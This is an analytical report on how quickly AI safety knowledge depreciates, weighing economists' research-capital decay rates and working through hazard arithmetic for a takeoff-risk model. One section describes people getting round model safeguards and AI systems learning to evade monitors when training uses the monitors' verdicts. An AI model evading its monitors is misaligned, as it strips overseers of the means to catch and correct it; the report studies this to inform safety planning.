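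Faster releases also leave less time to learn from each model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if developers advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) uses citations to track how long scientists keep using individual language models. But what scientists learn from a model may remain useful after they switch to another.

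Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps researchers gather evidence that the next one is safe. The plan relies on small gaps in capability between generations, so that what works on one model is likely to work on its successor. They still expect safety research to become harder to check, because more capable systems produce more complicated work and have more ways to misbehave. Their argument is about future systems and does not include a measured rate of loss.

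### What leaves with people and what papers preserve

Some safety knowledge disappears when researchers leave, just as a shipyard loses know-how when its welders leave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI systems under human control and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

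His reason for leaving matters for a model of knowledge. A researcher who leaves because the problem seems nearly solved takes their skills with them and stops adding to the stock of knowledge, even if everything already learned keeps its value. If the problem is not nearly solved, the loss of their future research may do more harm than the loss of their skills. One resignation does not give a turnover rate, so it cannot be compared with the 37 percent a year that Madsen considered for coal mines.

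How much knowledge a team loses when members resign depends on what they wrote down. Some AI safety researchers have little incentive to write. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the time needed to write a paper deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Many also feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models, and what they learn there may remain in internal documents or in a few people's heads.

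Published papers record only part of what later researchers would need. Only one of the ten papers in Navaie's sample met the standard for transparency and disclosure, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. In Iacono's broader sample, 7 of the 40 studies identified the exact version of a model they had tested. For the others, a later team might not know which system produced the original result, and could mistake a difference between versions for evidence that a safety method had stopped working.

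Papers do better at recording uncertainty. Nine of Navaie's ten discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties of their results. This can help people remember the conditions under which a method worked, and not only that it worked.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

The known failures and successes are a biased sample of safety work. People notice when a test fails on a famous new model or when a method is still in use years later. Few would report that an ordinary safety test worked as well this year as last year, and researchers do not usually announce that they have dropped a method. Nobody knows how many unnoticed cases there are for each noticed one.

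Suppose researchers listed 40 safety methods published in 2020 and found that developers still used 12 of them in 2026. The share in use would have fallen by about 18 percent a year. To get this figure, the researchers have to choose the methods without regard to whether they stayed in use. A list of only the 12 still in use would show no depreciation, and a list of only the other 28 would suggest that safety methods never last six years.

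They would also need to weigh the methods by how much risk each one removed. If two methods provided most of the protection and both survived, the loss of 28 others might hardly matter. If developers had kept the 12 because they were cheap or helped sell products, the remaining protection could be much less than 30 percent. A simple count would also give full value to a method that now worked only half as well.

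## Whether a research depreciation rate can be carried over to safety knowledge

Nobody has tracked a representative sample of safety methods through several generations of AI models. Until someone does, a modeler can leave decay out, guess a rate, or borrow one from the economics of research.

### The case for borrowing

Leaving decay out sets its rate to zero, which means that a safety test protects as well after ten years as on its first day. This is wrong for at least some safety work, since METR's time-horizon tasks no longer measure the newest models reliably. Making up a rate instead would leave critics with no evidence to check it against.

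Economists have argued about the depreciation rates of research capital since the 1970s and know a good deal about the errors in each method of estimating them. They also have far more data than anyone has on safety. Hall began with 28,937 yearly observations of US manufacturers, while the study of replication in alignment research covered ten papers.

Published depreciation rates give a modeler loose guidance. Apart from the negative rates and the extreme figures for a few industries, most lie between about 2 and 40 percent a year, which correspond to half-lives of 34 years and 1.4 years. A modeler would therefore need a special reason to assume that safety knowledge loses nine tenths of its value every year. Even within this range, the share of knowledge remaining after three years varies from 94 percent at the lowest rate to 22 percent at the highest.

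### The precedent of climate models

Climate economists already include knowledge stocks in models of a long-term danger. *WITCH A World Induced Technical Change Hybrid Model* (Bosetti, 2006) describes one such model, WITCH, as a growth model with a detailed energy sector. Technology in WITCH improves through research spending and experience building equipment.

*The WITCH 2016 Model* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2016) divides the world into 13 regions. Each region has a stock of energy research that depends on its own investment, the knowledge it already has, and knowledge from abroad. A larger stock lets a region get more energy services from the same fuel, or makes low-carbon technology more productive. How much a region gains from foreign knowledge depends on how far it is behind the technological frontier and how well it can absorb that knowledge.

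This is a good precedent for treating safety knowledge as a stock. Energy knowledge also reduces a harm that falls on everyone, and research done today can reduce it for decades. WITCH separates research from experience, which it measures by all the capacity ever installed worldwide, counting old installations as much as new ones. A risk model could likewise keep published findings in one stock and practical experience in another, with different decay parameters.

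The precedent is much weaker support for any particular rate. WITCH runs in five-year steps, so Gan's 18-month takeoff would fill less than a third of one step. At 15 percent depreciation a year, 44 percent of a stock survives a step, and at 40 percent only 8 percent does. These rates reasonably describe slow change in energy technology, but they cannot describe a loss that happens mostly in three months.

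Climate modelers can also check parts of their models against events. Emmerling and colleagues adjust the periods 2005, 2010 and 2015 to match energy and economic statistics where these exist. A modeler of AI catastrophe has no such yearly record with which to detect an error in the decay parameter.

### Copying

Depreciation rates estimated from profits and share prices count it as a loss when a rival copies a firm's method, although the method protects just as well after it is copied. The climate-economy model WITCH treats copying as a gain. According to IAMC's *Technological change in energy*, a documentation page from a consortium of climate-economy modelers, knowledge accumulated in other regions adds to a region's own energy knowledge.

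The difference can be large when several companies could cause a catastrophe. Suppose three companies each have a hazard rate of 0.0164 a month, for a combined rate of 0.0492, the limit that Gan uses. If one company finds a method that halves its hazard rate, the total falls to 0.0410, and then to 0.0246 if the other two copy the method. Copying triples the reduction in risk, but the inventor may lose its whole commercial advantage.

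Rates based on firms' output have the same problem. Hall points out that the data usually record price times quantity, and warns against confusing such results with true productivity, which is what matters for social welfare.

Removing copying from a private depreciation rate would noticeably lower the estimated hazard, though nobody has measured how much of the rate is due to copying. With Gan's figures for the yield of safety research, the full software rate of 31 percent would raise the hazard at the end of the takeoff period by 44 percent compared with no decay. If copying and obsolescence contribute equally, removing copying leaves a rate of 17 percent, which would raise the hazard by 22 percent.

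Copying can sometimes reduce safety, however. A secret test loses value if its questions leak and developers train their models on them, because a good score is then weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Knowing how a monitor works can also help someone evade it. A private rate may be more accurate for such methods, since secrecy makes them more effective as well as more profitable. Most training methods and findings work whether or not others know about them, so counting copying as a loss makes their rate too high.

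### Rising danger and double counting

The obsolescence of safety knowledge is hard to tell apart from rising danger. When a new AI model is riskier than the last one, its greater capability may have created new dangers, or the old safety methods may have stopped working. A risk model can count the same change twice if it contains both a hazard that rises with capability and a depreciation rate that includes obsolescence.

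Suppose an AI model can cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each of which adds 0.01 to the monthly hazard rate. Safety methods block eight of them, so the hazard rate is 0.02 instead of 0.10. The next model can cause one in those ten ways and in ten new ones. The old methods still block the same eight, so 12 remain open and the hazard rate is 0.12.

No method has stopped working, but a modeler who uses Gan's formula, in which knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), can describe the change in two ways:

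- The hazard without protection has doubled to 0.20, and knowledge now removes only 40 percent of it instead of 80 percent. S has fallen from 1.61 to 0.51.
- S is still 1.61, and the hazard without protection has risen to 0.60.

Either description gives the correct hazard rate of 0.12. Combining the higher hazard of 0.60 with the lower S of 0.51 gives 0.36, three times the correct rate.

This mistake is easy to make with Gan's hazard functions because he derives them from a forecast of the total risk. At full speed, the final hazard rate is 1.20 a month. Gan multiplies it by e^1.55 to remove the effect of all the safety knowledge the company has gained, and gets 5.6. This step assumes that none of the knowledge has decayed. If 15 percent had decayed each year, S would be 1.38 instead of 1.55, and the same final rate of 1.20 would imply 4.8 a month without safety knowledge. A modeler who keeps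 the 5.6 and also adds the decay gets a final hazard rate of 1.43 instead of 1.20.

As with transfer loss, whether 1.43 is an error depends on what the original forecast already includes. If the forecast allows for old methods failing on new models, the modeler should either refit the hazard functions or leave obsolescence out of the decay parameter.

Forgetting is less likely to be counted twice when a policy changes the timetable. A hazard that depends only on capability stays the same during a pause, so it cannot include what a company forgets while it waits. However, a forecast for development at full speed may already allow for some forgetting.

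### Years or capability

Depreciation rates are yearly, but a safety method may lose its value as AI systems become more capable, however long that takes. A yearly rate can still describe this loss if capability rises at a steady pace. In Gan's scenario the pace is not steady, because research is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

In his variant with transfer loss, half of the initial knowledge stops protecting by the end of the 18 months. This is equivalent to an average loss of 37 percent a year, but the average hides most of what happens:

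| Part of the takeoff period | Rise in capability index | Older knowledge lost | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 0.10 | 7 percent | 13 percent |
| Second six months | 0.20 | 13 percent | 24 percent |
| Last six months | 0.71 | 39 percent | 62 percent |

The company reaches the middle of the capability range after 15.1 months. The loss is equivalent to about 24 percent a year before that point and about 76 percent a year after it. Even the correct average rate would therefore underestimate the loss when the danger is greatest.

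A yearly rate also keeps removing knowledge during a pause in development, when transfer loss stops. The right rate depends on the speed of development. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months, the same loss of one half would equal only 21 percent a year.

A yearly depreciation rate is easier to justify for the research economists study than for AI safety knowledge. Hall writes that a firm's depreciation rate usually changes slowly, so a constant rate may be acceptable for ten years of research at a carmaker. It is less acceptable for a period in which AI systems speed up the research that makes old methods obsolete.

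Anyone who wants to use the 15 percent annual rate can convert it to the capability clock. The rate removes about 22 percent of an old stock over 18 months. Setting the transfer parameter d to 0.24, instead of Gan's 0.69, produces the same loss when capability advances at full speed, but no loss while capability stands still. This corrects the timing of the loss, but does not establish whether 22 percent is the right amount.

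Gan notes that safety research can also advance capability. If the company moves all its freed computing power into such research during a pause, capability keeps rising and some older safety knowledge no longer provides protection. Forgetting continues whether or not capability rises, so a single rate taken from research capital cannot represent both losses.

### What the 15 percent applies to

A 15 percent loss raises the hazard by different amounts in Aschenbrenner's and Gan's models because the models apply it to different quantities. The table adds a third possibility, in which the loss applies to the amount of hazard that knowledge removes. It uses the two levels of S that matter most in Gan's scenario: 1.55, which the company reaches at full speed, and 4.05, the minimum it needs to keep the final model below the limit on the hazard rate.

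| What falls by 15 percent | Rise in hazard when S is 1.55 | Rise in hazard when S is 4.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The factor by which knowledge divides the hazard, e^S | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| The stock S | 26 percent | 84 percent |
| The amount of hazard that knowledge removes | 56 percent | 846 percent |

The bottom row needs some explanation. At the end of the takeoff period, knowledge removes about 4.4 from the monthly hazard rate, lowering it from 5.6 to 1.20. If it removed 15 percent less, the hazard rate would rise by 0.67 to 1.87, or by 56 percent. When S is 4.05, knowledge removes more than 98 percent of the hazard, so removing 15 percent less would multiply the small remaining hazard by more than nine.

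The published rates correspond to different rows. In a production function, output depends on research capital through a power law. The closest counterpart is a hazard inversely proportional to the stock, which gives the 18 percent in the top row. Li and Hall's rates describe how fast the yearly profit from research shrinks. Their closest counterpart is the bottom row, because the yearly benefit of safety knowledge is the hazard it removes. Neither kind of estimate is for a quantity like S, which is the logarithm of an effect.

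The choice also determines whether safety research can keep reducing the hazard indefinitely. If 15 percent of S decays each year, S eventually levels off, as research capital does when spending is steady. If the rate applies to e^S instead, decay subtracts 0.16 from S each year, however large S is. Ordinary safety research adds 1.03 a year, so S keeps growing.

Applying the rate to e^S creates a different problem, because S can fall below zero. If research stopped when S was 1.55, S would reach zero after about nine and a half years and keep falling. Old safety knowledge would then make AI systems more dangerous than no knowledge at all, so a modeler would have to stop the decay at zero. It is safer to choose the quantity first and then ask what rate is plausible for it than to apply a well-known percentage to whichever variable is labeled knowledge.

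### Opponents and systems that adapt

The economists' rates describe markets, where old knowledge loses value when a rival sells something better. The old product still works as well as before. A ten-year-old computer runs its programs as fast as when it was new, even if nobody would pay much for it.

People and AI systems can make a safety method stop working. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from an AI model looks for a way round its safeguards, and can share one that works with thousands of others. An AI system may also learn to avoid a monitor, without anyone intending it, if training rewards behaviour the monitor does not catch. Antibiotics are a closer comparison for safety methods than computers are, because bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs doctors use most.

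Such a loss depends far more on how many rounds of training use the monitor's verdicts than on how many years pass. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of a model's attempts to cheat, and each round of training on its verdicts doubles the odds that an attempt is of a kind it misses. After seven rounds the monitor misses 56 percent of attempts, and after ten rounds 91 percent. At one round a week, a monitor that caught nearly everything would become almost useless in less than three months. If developers never used its verdicts in training, this kind of loss might not occur.

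A market rate can therefore be much too low for a method under constant attack and too high for one that nobody tries to defeat. Developers also repair safeguards after someone breaks them, and they can keep some tests secret or out of training. The rate of decay then depends partly on their own decisions, as it does for the firms that Hall studied.

A policy that changes behaviour can therefore also change the depreciation rate. For example, a rule against training on a monitor's verdicts might keep the monitor useful for years, and a model with a fixed decay parameter would leave out this benefit.

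### What the rate does to the hazard

Despite these objections, a borrowed rate can still show how much depends on the answer. The arithmetic below is original and does not come from Gan's papers. It uses his yield of 0.0861 a month and leaves his hazard functions fixed. It applies a yearly rate to S, because that is the simplest way to add decay to his equation:

dS/dt = 0.0861 − δS

Here δ is the monthly decay rate. For a loss of 15 percent a year, δ is −ln(0.85)/12, or 0.0135. Starting from zero, the stock after t months is

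S(t) = (0.0861/δ) · (1 − e^(−δt))

With no decay, S after 18 months is 18 × 0.0861, or 1.55. With 15 percent decay, it is 6.36 × 0.216, or 1.38. Since the hazard is proportional to e^(−S), this difference of 0.174 makes the final hazard e^0.174 = 1.19 times as high as it is with no decay. With 40 percent decay, S is 1.08 and the final hazard is 1.60 times as high.

| Decay per year | S after 18 months | Final hazard compared with no decay | Probability of catastrophe in the 18 months | Level at which S settles |
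|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | the same | 75 percent | none, S keeps rising |
| 5 percent | 1.49 | 6 percent higher | 77 percent | 20.1 |
| 15 percent | 1.38 | 19 percent higher | 80 percent | 6.4 |
| 31 percent | 1.19 | 44 percent higher | 84 percent | 2.8 |
| 40 percent | 1.08 | 60 percent higher | 87 percent | 2.0 |

Decay has a moderate effect over 18 months because the company learns at a steady pace, and the average piece of knowledge is only nine months old at the end. The yield matters more than the decay parameter over this period. Assuming a 60 percent risk under regulation implies a lower yield, which would make the final hazard about 2.4 times as high even without decay.

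The table leaves out knowledge from before the takeoff period. Gan starts S at zero, so any protection the company already has is part of his hazard functions and cannot decay. Suppose this earlier knowledge was worth 2 units of S. At 15 percent a year, it would lose 0.43 units in 18 months, which would raise the final hazard by another 54 percent. At 40 percent a year, it would lose 1.07 units and nearly triple the hazard. The table therefore understates the effect of decay for a field that starts the period with a lot of useful knowledge.

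Refitting the hazard functions to the forecast of 75 percent offsets most of the increase in hazard from decay. Refitting multiplies the functions by 0.87 for 15 percent decay and by 0.68 for 40 percent. The final hazard is then 4 or 9 percent higher than without decay, instead of 19 or 60 percent.

With 15 percent decay, S eventually settles at 0.0861/0.0135, or about 6.4. With 40 percent decay, it settles at about 2.0. The gap before rounding is 4.34, so the two long-run hazards differ by a factor of e^4.34, or about 76. This result assumes that the share of computing power for safety and the yield never change. The full difference also takes years to appear, because the stock needs 4.3 years to get halfway to its final level at 15 percent decay and 1.4 years at 40 percent.

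The effect of these levels depends on the danger that remains when development stops. Without safety knowledge, Gan's final model has a hazard rate of 2.82 a month from use alone. With S at 6.4, this falls to 0.0049 a month, or about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe each year. With S at 2.0, it falls only to 0.37 a month, or about a 99 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

If the danger continues, any constant decay of S, however slow, also makes a catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard stops falling at some positive level. Without decay, knowledge keeps growing and the hazard approaches zero fast enough for the total future hazard to be finite, so humanity might survive indefinitely. Gan avoids this question in his main scenario by counting hazard only during the takeoff period. A modeler who looks further ahead should not rule out long-term survival on the basis of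 a 15 percent rate borrowed from research capital.

Decay also makes it harder for a regulator to meet both a limit on the hazard rate and a deadline. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for a plan to meet both, on the generous assumption that the company puts all its computing power into safety for 30 months. Without decay, the minimum is 0.57 times his central estimate of productivity. It rises to 0.70 times with 15 percent decay and 1.01 times with 40 percent, so at 40 percent decay no plan could meet both if his central estimate is right.

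### A defensible use for each kind of estimate

None of the published rates measures how fast safety knowledge stops providing protection, but some can still supply values for a sensitivity test. Rates estimated from citations suit slow obsolescence, and rates from studies of production suit the forgetting of practical skills. Rates for private research are more useful for a high case than for a central one. A modeler should not average the rows below, because they measure different losses, or add them together, because several include the same obsolescence and the sum would count it more than once.

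| Kind of estimate | What it measures | Range | Likely error for safety knowledge | Defensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' output | Effect of research on a firm's revenue | −11 to −1 percent a year in Hall's main periods | Too low, since the negative rates are probably artifacts | None as a decay parameter |
| Models of firms' costs | Savings that would justify a firm's research | 18 to 29 percent a year | Too high for methods that survive copying | A check on other private rates |
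| Stock-market value | Profits that investors expect from research | About 20 to 40 percent a year | Too high because of copying, too low if AI advances very fast | A high case |
| Profits and research budgets | Profit the owner can keep | 11 to 73 percent a year by industry, about 31 to 35 percent for software | Same as for stock-market value | A high case, with software as the nearest industry |
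| Prices of acquired companies | What buyers pay for intangible assets | 24 to 32 percent a year | Too high because of copying, with added error from which companies get sold | A check on other private rates |
| Patent renewals | Value of legal protection | 2 to 27 percent a year | Unclear | A check on the width of the range |
| Inventors' own valuations | Remaining private value of an invention | 8 to 9 percent a year at first, then about 2 percent | Probably too low, since owners may overvalue their inventions | A low case |
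| Patent citations | Usefulness to later inventors | 3 to 12 percent a year | Too low if AI advances faster than other technology, too high where methods become routine | A low case for obsolescence, preferably tied to progress instead of years |
| Interrupted production | Loss of practical skill within an organization | 0 to 25 percent a month | Too high for written findings | Forgetting of unwritten skills, from zero to a few percent a month |
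| Accidents and launch failures | How long an organization performs better afterwards | Mines back to normal by about the fifth year; 11 or 66 percent a year for launches | Unclear, because attention fades as well as knowledge | Modeling attention and effort separately from knowledge |
| Gan's transfer loss | Assumed loss as capability rises | Half over the takeoff period | Unknown, because no data support the number | A test of several values, including zero |
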